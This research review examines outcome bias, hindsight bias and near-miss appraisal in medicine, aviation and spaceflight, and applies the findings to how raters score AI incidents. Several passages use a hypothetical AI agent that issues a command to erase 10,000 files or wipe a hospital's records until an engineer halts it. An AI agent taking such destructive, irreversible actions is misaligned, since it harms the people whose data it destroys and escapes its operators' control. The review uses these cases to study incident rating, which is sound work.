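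One of the failed attempts is a Brazilian study. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) tested 431 people and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. The pooled effect across all comparisons was d = 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval is oddly lopsided around 0.12, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. The other failed attempt is so similar in subject and wording that the two may share a data set. The meta-analyses still make it very unlikely that hindsight bias is an illusion, but its size evidently varies a good deal between groups and tasks.

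### Doctors reviewing other doctors

Doctors are better stand-ins than students or online volunteers for people who review incidents as part of their work, because hospitals regularly ask doctors to read a case and judge the care.

An early study of this kind, by Caplan and colleagues in 1991, concerned anaesthetists. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports that Caplan's reviewers more often judged care inadequate when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary. So the degree of harm can affect the verdict even when every patient was harmed.

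Van Sassen and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 doctors in Rotterdam who supervise trainee general practitioners. Each supervisor read six cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering another that was also likely. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never tests for a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because there was a clot. Each supervisor saw three good endings and three bad ones, and scored the trainee in each case from 1 to 10.

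The average grade was 6.26 after good endings and 5.25 after bad ones, though the mistake was the same in both versions. The lowest passing grade in the Netherlands is 6, so the ending alone moved the average trainee from a pass to a fail.

The supervisors also wrote feedback. About 97% of their points concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the outcome, although the outcome had shifted their scores by a full point. The scores did not change significantly when the supervisors rated the trainees again after writing the feedback. Sensible written reasons are therefore weak evidence that a rater has ignored the outcome.

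Neither study included readers who saw no ending. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*. They sent Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners four cases, randomly supplying a good ending, a bad ending or none. The 191 doctors who took part rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. Each table cell gives the results for a good ending, no ending and a bad ending, in that order.

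| Case | Doctors who judged the care adequate | Estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Headache | No significant difference | 7%, 7%, 8% |
| Abdominal pain | 88%, 84%, 44% | 20%, 15%, 32% |
| Trauma | 43%, 31%, 9% | 32%, 32%, 44% |
| Chest pain | 24%, 8%, 5% | 38%, 49%, 62% |

In three of the four cases, the ending affected both judgements. Compared with the middle figures, a bad ending for abdominal pain cut the share of doctors who found the care adequate by 40 percentage points, while a good ending added only four. Bad endings also raised the estimated chance of a bad outcome in all three cases. Good endings had no consistent effect on that estimate, which was lower for chest pain, the same for trauma and slightly higher for abdominal pain.

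The chest pain case is the main sign that a good ending can lead doctors to excuse poor care. Plaum and colleagues chose it as an example of bad treatment, and only 8% of doctors who saw no ending thought the care adequate, compared with 24% of those who saw a good ending. This result is only suggestive, because the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap slightly and the researchers tested all three groups together.

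Raters could score harmful AI incidents higher than ones that ended well only because harm inflates the scores, so the gap alone doesn't show that they underrate the incidents that ended well. Plaum and colleagues' results are much stronger evidence of inflation than of underrating. Experiments built specifically around near misses address underrating more directly.

Other studies of clinicians have found similar effects. In a British survey by Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), 93 doctors scored the care in three cases where the patient either recovered or died soon after going home. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, an article on the St Emlyn's medical education blog, summarises and appraises the study. Doctors rated the treatment of a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. For a headache, the ratings were adequate and poor. The outcome had no effect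 on ratings in a chest pain case. Banham-Hall and Stevens call this hindsight bias, but outcome bias is the better name because the doctors were rating care, not foreseeability. The article notes that the study was small, took place at a single centre and was unclear about recruitment. It also notes that every case drew the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent, so disagreement between doctors was a separate problem from the bias.

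In *The impact of hindsight bias on the diagnosis of perioperative events*, Millan, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) tested hindsight bias in the strict sense by asking 113 anaesthesia staff at two American academic hospitals to estimate the probability of three possible causes of a patient's low blood pressure or low oxygen. Some staff read at the start which cause had turned out to be correct. For four of the six causes, knowing this made them more likely to give the correct cause a higher probability, by factors of 1.8 to 3.7.

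Knowing about cognitive biases does not seem to protect people from them. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016) gave eight ambiguous cases to physicians who belonged to a society for improving diagnosis, and asked them to spot biases in the treating doctor's thinking. The physicians reported twice as many biases when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis, and they did not agree on which biases were present.

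Experience doesn't help much either. Seniority made no difference in Banham-Hall and Stevens' survey, nor did years of practice in Plaum and colleagues' study. Roese and Vohs describe the wider evidence as mixed. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Experts in AI safety may rate incidents better than lay people for other reasons, but it isn't safe to assume that they are immune to outcome or hindsight bias.

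### How an ending gets into a judgement

Roese and Vohs review several mental processes behind hindsight bias, including memory updating. When people learn how something ended, they connect the ending with what they already know, and facts that fit it become easier to recall than facts that don't. In a 2005 study by Louie, people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen mostly had thoughts that fit the outcome they were given.

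This process may be a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis et al., 2025) describes and follows up earlier work by Groß and colleagues. In that earlier work, people who learned true values for some objects misremembered their own earlier estimates of other objects in the same domain as closer to the truth than they had been. They also became better at estimating new objects. This memory distortion matters less for incident raters, who seldom made an earlier estimate.

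A second process is sense-making, in which people build a causal story that leads to the ending. The more coherent the story, the more inevitable the ending seems. Surprising endings can produce especially strong hindsight bias if people find a satisfying explanation for them. Fischhoff compares this backward reasoning to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost.

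His first experiment also shows sense-making in how students judged particular facts. They rated the relevance of each sentence in the passage on a seven-point scale. They gave the sentence about British officers learning caution a higher rating when it helped to explain the ending they had read. It scored 5.8 among those who read that the British had won, 4.3 among those who read no ending, and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

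Something similar could happen with a report about a halted AI agent. Readers might consider having an alert engineer on staff an important fact about the company if the report ends with that engineer stopping a deletion, but dismiss the same staffing as irrelevant and focus on the missing backup if it ends with lost data. No experiment described here tested this, but Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest it.

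The third process is ease of explanation. When an ending is easy to explain, people take that as a sign that it was predictable. Roese and Vohs describe experiments in which participants gave either two or ten reasons for what had happened. Those who gave two showed more hindsight bias, because the difficulty of finding ten made the ending seem less foreseeable. The effect disappeared when participants could blame the difficulty on something else, such as the lighting in the room. An incident with a one-line explanation, such as "the safeguard caught it", may therefore look safer than one that needs a page.

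People's wish to see the world as orderly and to protect their self-esteem can also affect how foreseeable they think an event was. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who were in control of a bad event tend to claim that nobody could have foreseen it, whereas bystanders tend to claim that it was foreseeable. Outside raters are bystanders, so they may disagree with an AI company's staff about how foreseeable a failure was, even if both are honest.

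Researchers understand outcome bias less well. Baron and Hershey proposed that an ending draws attention to the arguments that fit it. To test this, they asked students to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. The ratings shifted as predicted when a physician chose surgery, but not when the patient chose it or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. In a later experiment, some participants wrote that a good result showed that the doctor was lucky, as if luck were a lasting trait. Aiyer and colleagues found that people who read about a success were more likely to think that others would have made the same choice. In an exploratory analysis, this belief explained about 15% of the outcome bias.

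The accounts of hindsight bias all describe a process that people hardly notice. That may be why, as *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

### Why some cases show no effect

The type of illness does not explain why the ending made no difference in some cases. For headache, the ending had no effect in the Dutch study but a strong one in the British survey, and the reverse was true for chest pain.

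A better explanation is that the ending matters less when the quality of the conduct is clear. Plaum and colleagues' headache case described excellent care, and they suggest that outcome bias may be stronger where care is worse. They add that the bad outcome is rare, and that doctors recognised this whichever ending they read. All three groups put its probability at about 7% or 8%. The ending seems to have had little influence on doctors who already had a firm estimate.

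Very poor conduct can hide the effect of a bad ending, because when only 8% of doctors think the care adequate to begin with, a death cannot lower that figure by much.

The effect of the ending may also depend on whether the decision influenced it. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, one of the seven pairs showed no effect. In that pair, a doctor ordered a test so inaccurate that the best treatment was the same whatever the result. The patient's recovery depended on the treatment, not the test, so students may have seen that the recovery had no bearing on the decision to order the test.

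Some null results may also be due to small samples. If 93 doctors are split evenly between two endings, a test at the usual 5% threshold will miss a true effect of d = 0.39 slightly more than half the time. The ending of the British survey's chest pain case could therefore have had a moderate effect that the survey did not detect.

For AI incidents, this suggests that endings will distort ratings most when the severity is neither clearly high nor clearly low. Raters will probably be alarmed by an agent that tries to wipe a hospital's live patient records, and not by a chatbot that gets a film's release date wrong, however the case ends. The ending could affect the rating much more when an agent makes a risky change with partial permission and an untested backup.

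### From quality of care to severity

Participants in the experiments above judged how good a decision was, how competent somebody was, or how likely an outcome had been. None of the experiments asked them to rate the severity of an event, so how far the results apply to severity scores depends on which of these judgements the score includes.

Potential severity is calculated from estimates of likelihood. The agent whose command had a 40% chance of destroying 10,000 files scored 4,000. Fischhoff's students put the odds of an ending about twice as high when they had read that it happened. If a rater did the same after a harmless ending, the odds of the files surviving would rise from 60:40 to about 118:40. The estimated chance of loss would fall to 25%, and potential severity to about 2,500 files. Had the files been lost, the same shift would have raised the estimated chance of loss to 57%,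 and potential severity to about 5,700 files. The same command would therefore score more than twice as high after a loss as after a harmless ending. The size of the shift comes from students reading about wars and psychotherapy, so the calculation only illustrates how hindsight bias could affect severity ratings and doesn't predict the actual effect.

Judgements of decision quality affect a severity score only if the rater mixes conduct with harm, which is easiest under a single overall label.

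None of the experiments varied press coverage, so they offer no evidence on whether publicity makes a harmless chatbot output look more serious. The best of them also gave readers all the relevant facts, which raters of AI incidents seldom have. If scores for real incidents differ by outcome as much as they do in these experiments, part of that difference could be sound inference from the outcome about facts the raters lack.

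## Near misses in spaceflight and aviation

In a near miss, nobody got hurt, which suggests a low severity rating, but somebody very nearly did, which suggests a high one. Most experiments on outcome bias compare a good outcome with a bad one, so it is hard to tell whether people overrate harm or underrate lucky escapes. Researchers who study spaceflight, aviation and natural hazards have added the near miss as a third outcome. Some also tested people who had not heard of any near miss, as a baseline.

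Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have done much of this work. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but evaluate near misses as successes, and so feel safer after them. A near miss looks like a success by most of the measures an organisation checks, because the spacecraft works or the plane lands, and nobody has to explain a loss. To see the danger, people have to imagine an outcome that did not happen. Peter Madsen, a frequent co-author of theirs, says in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* that people "over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened".

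### A project manager who got lucky

In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success. Both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley see this as a lost chance for both the manager and the organisation to learn, because nobody holds the manager to account.

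The matching ratings for the near miss and the success do not prove that people underrated the near miss. If the manager made the same decisions in all three versions, a fair judge would rate them alike, and the rating after the failure might be the wrong one. A near miss could reasonably count a little against the manager, since it reveals a weakness that an uneventful mission would not. But that would justify only a small difference between the near miss and the success, which would be hard to detect.

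The follow-up experiments are better evidence of underrating because they had a baseline. Participants planned daily operations and consulted estimates of wheel damage, and students could earn payoffs, according to screenshots in Dillon and Tinsley's electronic supplement. In one experiment, every participant received the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier option. Both groups had the same options and data, so the difference came from the extra paragraph.

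People could rationally lower their estimate of the risk slightly after a near miss, because the feared failure did not happen. Dillon and Tinsley considered this possibility and distinguished statistical risk, the calculated chance of failure, from perceived risk, how dangerous a situation feels. They concluded that near misses lowered perceived risk without necessarily lowering people's estimates of the chance of failure. They speculated that the feeling comes from association, while the estimate comes from following rules.

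If Dillon and Tinsley are right, a near miss can lower a severity rating even when the rater's probability estimates show no hindsight bias. A rater could estimate a 40% chance that an agent would have destroyed 10,000 files and still label the event "minor" because it didn't feel dangerous.

### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost happened

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later hazards and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened avoid this complacency and are more willing to protect themselves.

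Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. The same event can support both interpretations. If a random arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the owner may conclude that the house is safe, or that a mudslide will bury it one day. The risk-communication writer Sandman similarly describes the two types as ways of seeing a near miss more than as kinds of near miss.

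People judge a near miss mainly by its visible harm. When an event leaves no damage, they tend to take it as a sign of resilience, but they are more likely to see vulnerability when a description draws attention to the harm it almost caused. Dillon and Tinsley (2015) tested this with a hurricane threat in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. Participants read about an earlier near miss with no negative consequences, one with striking negative details, or neither. Those who read about the near miss with no negative consequences were the least likely to take protective measures.

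People who read about a harmless near miss were less cautious than people who read about no near miss, as we would expect if people underrate harmless near misses. Dillon and Tinsley also measured two possible explanations for this, willingness to take risks and general optimism. Willingness to take risks was similar across the groups, but people who read about the harmless near miss became more optimistic, and this statistically accounted for their reduced caution. The optimism explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers did not assign people to be optimistic.

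How dramatic a near miss is also affects whether people look for lessons in it. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, contrasts harrowing escapes, such as a firefighter leaving a building moments before it collapses, with small everyday failures that cause no immediate harm. People look for lessons after the rare harrowing escapes, but they usually misinterpret or ignore the far more common everyday failures.

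Studies in other settings have also found that near misses reassure people. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who read about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in risk. Field data published by Kunreuther and colleagues in 1978 showed that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) reported similar reactions to imaginary cyber-attacks, and cyber-attacks have more in common with AI agents than floods do.

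Sandman overstates the evidence when he calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much likelier to find near misses reassuring than alarming. Dillon cites a study by Dow and Cutter of people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Those unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Their experience with Bertha was closer to a false alarm than to some near misses, but it could have made them complacent and mostly didn't.

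People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* introduces a ten-item scale of how strongly a person tends to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience, and tests it on 298 people recruited online. Their scores predicted how they responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. Two raters who read the same incident entry may therefore disagree because of temperament. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of these differences, but it cannot remove a tendency that most of the raters share.

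### Pilots judging other pilots

Pilots learn a great deal from other pilots' mistakes, so how they judge close calls has practical consequences. Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, studied an often fatal mistake in which a pilot qualified to fly only by sight enters cloud or fog, where safe flight depends on instruments.

In the first study described by Dolan (2019) in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, 142 pilots read scenarios in which a pilot took off into questionable weather. The scenarios began identically but ended differently. In one, the flight was uneventful. In another, the pilot accidentally flew into cloud but turned round and regained clear conditions. In a third, the pilot flew into cloud and crashed. The participants then rated the pilot's decision-making and the amount of risk taken.

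They judged the pilots who crashed more harshly than those who had an uneventful flight, and they judged the pilots who had a close call much like those whose flight was uneventful. Walmsley points out that a close call may need considerably more luck than an uneventful flight to end safely. The caution about the project manager also applies here. All the pilots made the same decision to depart, so the ratings after a crash could be too harsh, rather than the ratings after a close call too lenient.

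Walmsley and Gilbey also found no evidence that reading one of the endings changed participants' own later decisions, although the study was large enough to detect such an effect. This fits poorly with Dillon and Tinsley's finding that near misses lead to riskier choices. The null result suggests that people can misjudge somebody else's close call without becoming more reckless themselves, but it does not refute the earlier finding, because the tasks differed.

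The second study tested hindsight bias. Another 62 pilots read about three planned flights and stated how confident they were that each would end safely, turn back or crash. Ten days later they learned the endings and tried to recall their predictions. For flights that ended safely or in a crash, they remembered being more confident in the actual ending than they had been. Walmsley warns against generalising to all pilots, since most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

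In a later study that included more experienced pilots, Martins, Köbrich and colleagues gave four scenarios to 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*. Outcomes affected pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command as much as those with fewer.

None of the endings that Martins and colleagues classed as negative was a fatal crash. In one, bad weather forced the pilot to abandon a landing and go round again with minimum fuel. In another, a downdraught forced an emergency escape manoeuvre. Pilots still rated decisions with these endings worse than decisions that led to an uneventful flight, so people do not always judge close calls as successes. One plausible reason is that these endings involved visible trouble that forced the crew to act, whereas Walmsley and Gilbey's close call ended with the pilot back in clear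 air. Nobody has tested that comparison directly.

### Which near misses led airlines to improve

Airlines have safety departments, regulators and strong reasons to take near misses seriously, so they might respond to them better than people reading short scenarios in experiments. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined whether they do, using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007.

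Their method was fixed-effects Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events such as accidents. In simplified form, a model of this type is:

log(expected count for an airline in a period) = the airline's own constant + β × its earlier experience of near misses + other factors

The constant accounts for lasting differences between airlines, such as the kind of routes they fly, so β reflects changes within each airline over time. A negative β means that the count fell as experience accumulated.

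Airlines improved after their own accidents and after accidents at other airlines, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Near misses led to changes only where there were obvious signs of major risk. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that, to lead to changes, a near miss had to belong to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before.

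Airlines learned from a near miss mainly when earlier accidents had already shown them the danger. This agrees with the experiments, in which a near miss prompts caution when the possible harm is easy to see. But it defeats much of the purpose of studying near misses, which is to find dangers before they cause an accident.

The study cannot show how much the airlines lost by ignoring the other near misses. Some of those events may have been as harmless as they looked, with little to teach. Regulators or manufacturers may also have responded to the obvious dangers at the same time as the airlines, and their contribution can be hard to separate in a regression. Madsen claims only that near misses which airlines consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks". He also says that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, so other industries probably overlook more.

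In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, broke through a 14-foot metal fence and came to rest near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". Such approaches had worked before, even though the runway was rather short for a Boeing 737. Madsen and colleagues call this a clear example of the normalisation of deviance, in which a risky practice becomes routine because nothing bad seems to follow from it.

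The pilots had some reason to trust a long run of harmless outcomes, which is evidence of low risk, as Grilo's calculation about high-risk years shows. But a count of safe landings omits how much runway was left each time. A plane that stops 20 metres from the end and one that stops 500 metres from it both count as safe, even though the difference between them is the best warning available. Near-miss records should therefore include how close each event came to harm.

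Even precise measurements of closeness can be ambiguous. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of data from four US airports with advanced equipment for tracking aircraft on the ground. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Airport | Within three seconds of collision | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 |
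|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Writing about Atlanta, Madsen and colleagues ask whether more frequent near collisions mean that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are more skilled at moving aircraft close together. The published counts give Atlanta a slightly lower rate than Minneapolis, although Georgetown University's article puts it 31% higher. The question therefore fits Memphis better, but five events in one month are too few for a firm conclusion. Answering it would require finding out whether skill or luck kept the aircraft apart, which more data of the same kind would not show.

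Counts of near misses also depend on whether people recognise them. Madsen and his co-authors studied records of in-flight anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. According to BYU News, people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. A rise in recorded near misses can therefore reflect better attention, without any increase in danger.

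### Closeness to harm in a radiation clinic

A hospital survey separates luck from safeguards more carefully than the spaceflight and aviation studies do. In *Psychological safety and near miss events in radiation oncology*, Kundu, Jung and colleagues surveyed 127 staff in a department that treats cancer with radiation, and 95 replied. The staff considered six versions of a case in which something could go wrong with the heart clearance that a patient with a pacemaker needs before treatment. They rated each version from 1 (failure) to 7 (success) and estimated, on another seven-point scale, how likely colleagues would be to report it.

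| What happened | Success rating | Likelihood that colleagues would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checked, and the patient had no pacemaker | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| A systematic check prevented harm | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| The patient happened to have no pacemaker | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| An incidental check prevented harm | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| The patient had a pacemaker but suffered no ill effects | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| The patient had a pacemaker and developed an irregular heartbeat | 1.2 | 6.5 |

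These staff rightly rated all three lucky escapes as failures, only slightly better than the case in which the patient came to harm. They were also right to rate a systematic check very differently from an incidental one, although both protected the patient.

Kundu and colleagues may have gotten a different result from Dillon and Tinsley because they showed each person all six versions, which makes the role of luck easy to notice. Someone rating an AI incident sees only the version that happened. Clinical training may also have helped, since staff in the department presumably knew why an unchecked pacemaker is dangerous.

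Expected reporting rose with closeness to harm, from 4.6 when the patient happened to have no pacemaker to 6.1 when the patient had one but stayed well. This difference may not be a bias. Suppose one patient in 50 has a pacemaker, and one in ten of those would be harmed by treatment without clearance. Before anyone knows whether this patient has a pacemaker, skipping the check carries a risk of 1 in 500. Once treatment begins, the risk is 1 in 10 if the patient has one and zero if not. People who find the pacemaker case more serious may be judging the risk at that later point. A hospital that wants to fix its procedures should still care equally about both cases, because the lapse was the same.

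Closeness can also mislead raters, because it concerns the probability of harm and not its size. An AI agent one keystroke from deleting a folder of old invoices is closer to harm than an agent two steps from wiping a hospital's records, but losing the hospital's records would be far more serious.

Expected reporting of successful systematic checks was low, at 2.2 out of 7, which fits Tamuz's warning about layers of protection. If a check intercepts ten pacemakers a month, nobody will learn this from the incident reports, even if staff judge each event correctly.

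People may also keep quiet about near misses for social reasons. Only 15% of respondents would mind if a colleague submitted an incident report about them, but 45% assumed that others would mind. Staff who felt safe to speak up were more willing to report incidental catches and cases where a patient with a pacemaker escaped harm. A companion study, *Missing the near miss* (Kundu, Jung and Valle, 2021), again found that willingness to report depended on how staff perceived the event. Both studies used hypothetical cases, so actual reporting may differ.

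### From cockpits to halted AI agents

Like the near misses in these studies, a halted agent mishap can be told as a reassuring story or an alarming one using the same facts. For example, an incident database could describe the agent that issued a command to erase 10,000 files with the sentence "An engineer stopped an AI agent before it deleted any files" or with "An AI agent was about to erase 10,000 files with no backup when an engineer happened to open the folder." Both are accurate, but the hurricane experiments suggest that raters would find the second more serious because it mentions the harm and the role of luck. A description of about 500 characters has room for those details, but an editor has to choose to include them.

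None of these studies asked people to rate the severity of an AI incident, and the participants were often in a different position from a rater. Those who decided about flood insurance or evacuation were thinking about protecting themselves, so they resemble a company that runs an AI agent more than an outsider who rates the company's mishap. If the company takes a halted deletion as proof that its controls work, it may give the agent wider permissions. The studies of project managers and pilots are closer to a rater's task, but they measured judgements of conduct rather than severity.

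Aviation also has better data on base rates than AI does. Madsen and colleagues put the risk of US commercial flights at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Because that rate is well established, an airline that relaxes after a close call is probably making a mistake. Nobody knows the equivalent rate for a new type of AI agent, so a low severity rating for an incident that was stopped in time doesn't necessarily show bias. The experiments avoided this problem by giving both groups the same failure data.

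Aviation's advantage is smaller for near misses than for accidents. NASA runs a voluntary system in which pilots and others report safety problems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for a database of AI agent failures, notes that NASA says these reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. The airport figures are more useful because the equipment tracked ordinary movements as well as dangerous ones, so the dangerous ones can be measured as a share of the total. A company could calculate a similar share by counting every command its agents issue and every one that a person or a permission check stops, but this cannot be done with incident databases built from news reports.

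The people who supply the information also differ. Pilots and radiation staff know what normal work looks like and can recognise a departure from it, but journalists covering an agent mishap seldom can. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), aviation and healthcare have formal systems that collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, while processes for AI are only beginning to emerge. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) likewise describes AI incident analysis as being at an early stage, whereas forecasting incidents is established practice in other safety-critical fields.

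The airlines in the study learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but many AI agent mishaps will be of kinds that have not yet caused one. If AI companies behave like airlines, they will respond to a halted deletion only after a similar deletion has destroyed something important. They could easily do worse, because airlines pay so much attention to near misses.

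*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI set up easy ways to report near misses, protect the people who report them, and routinely use the reports to improve tests and operating rules. The hospital survey supports protecting these people, since fear of how colleagues would react appears to keep some near misses from being reported. The reports would not correct a biased severity score, but a rater could learn from them what stopped the agent and how often the same thing had happened before.

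This research applies less well to viral chatbot outputs. Many of them were never close to injuring anyone, so a low score for potential severity may be correct. The near-miss studies mostly explain why raters underrate real danger, and overrating a harmless but widely seen output would need a different explanation.

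## What AI incident records show about events that ended without harm

No published study appears to have directly tested whether people who rate AI incidents show outcome bias or hindsight bias. Such a study would give raters the same incident with different endings, as Baron and Hershey did with medical decisions, and compare the severity scores. The evidence is indirect and consists of figures on how well raters agree, the rules they follow when harm is uncertain, and the kinds of events the databases record.

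The closest experiments concern how people judge machines in general. Hidalgo's *How Humans Judge Machines* describes experiments that randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge the actions of either a machine or a human. A statistical model then used how harmful and how intentional each action seemed to people to predict how morally wrong they thought it was. According to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, people who judged machines seemed to care mostly about the harm.

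If incident raters think the same way, outcomes might affect their ratings of AI even more than doctors' ratings of other doctors. But the model used people's impressions of harm rather than comparing different outcomes of the same story. People may also have good reason to ignore a machine's intentions if they believe it has none.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that individual biases can affect the results when people review incidents and assess their harm by hand. It does not test this claim, and the biases it mentions concern matters such as politics, gender and nationality. It recommends regular audits for misclassified incidents, but these would catch outcome bias only if the auditors looked for it.

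### How well human raters agree

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. When reports could not confirm whether harm had fully occurred, the coders used a yes-or-no flag to record a plausible worst case. This flag is the closest the study comes to rating potential severity. To measure agreement, two coders independently rated 150 randomly chosen incidents before discussing any of them.

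The pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) was much smaller. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of 10 types of harm for each incident, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They also assigned each incident a risk level from the European Union's AI Act. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

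| What two people rated | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm | Jiao and colleagues | alpha 0.73 |
| How the system failed | Jiao and colleagues | alpha 0.67 |
| Worst-case flag | Jiao and colleagues | kappa 0.58 |
| Severity of harm | MIT AI Risk Repository | weighted kappa 0.31 |
| AI Act risk level | MIT AI Risk Repository | weighted kappa 0.56 |

The table seems to show that people agree less about what could have happened than about what did. That is plausible, but the figures of 0.58 and 0.73 are only roughly comparable, mainly because kappa and alpha both depend on how often coders use each answer. The choice between kappa and alpha matters little with only two coders.

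Suppose two coders agree about a flag on 90% of incidents. If each flags half the incidents, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each flags only one incident in ten, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. A rarely used flag can therefore have a low kappa even when coders seldom disagree. Harm categories have many possible answers, so chance agreement is usually lower.

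By a standard approximation, the margin of sampling error is at least 0.13 either way for the kappa of 0.58 and roughly 0.09 for the alpha of 0.73, so the two ranges overlap. Jiao and colleagues treat the worst-case flags as indicative only. They also call their findings about how systems failed provisional because, by convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80.

Agreement on severity was even lower in the MIT pilot, and uneven use of the scale may again partly explain this. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) found that 1,166 of the 1,498 tracker incidents they analysed had the second-lowest of six recorded values for direct financial harm. If the human reviewers also gave most harms the same low score, chance agreement was high, and a few disagreements could lower kappa a lot.

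The reviewers agreed more on AI Act risk levels. These depend mainly on a system's purpose, so a rater can usually assign one without knowing how the incident ended. Ten incidents are too few to show that outcomes make severity harder to rate, because moving a single incident to another level changes the share of exact matches by 10 percentage points.

Reviewers in the pilot had instructions to use only the incident reports and ignore anything else they knew. This may reduce the influence of publicity they remember, but the reports still include how each incident ended.

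*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that CSET reduced variation between annotators by repeatedly revising its definitions, examples and procedures, but did not eliminate it. Part of the remaining variation came from annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Agreement also varies widely between questions. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations responded to AI incidents. Their overall agreement was substantial, but their kappa for measures against conflicts of interest was only 0.17.

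*The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 public records about AI agents, does not report how often its two reviewers agreed on labels. The second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so their judgments were not independent.

Low agreement among raters means that a future experiment on outcome bias would need many raters or many incidents, because so much random variation can hide a moderate effect. Low agreement doesn't show that the raters are biased.

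### When the ending determines the type of harm

In 2025, an AI weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the incident under "Autonomy", as a loss of rights and freedoms, because the student suffered no bodily injury. They describe the system's error as ordinary and blame the incident's severity on the school's procedure, which didn't require a person to confirm the alert before an armed response.

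The code correctly records what happened. But if an officer had fired, the same error and procedure would probably have led to a code for injury or death. Anyone searching the data for physical danger to children will miss this incident unless they also search for lost liberty. The worst-case flag doesn't solve the problem, because coders used it when reports left the harm unclear, and here the reports were clear that nobody was hurt.

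Jiao and colleagues also coded a fatal case by its outcome. A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, and they coded the harm as loss of life. They recorded the psychological process that preceded the death in a separate category, for how the system failed. Had the teenager survived, they would presumably have coded the harm as psychological, although the chatbot's design and the conversations would have been the same.

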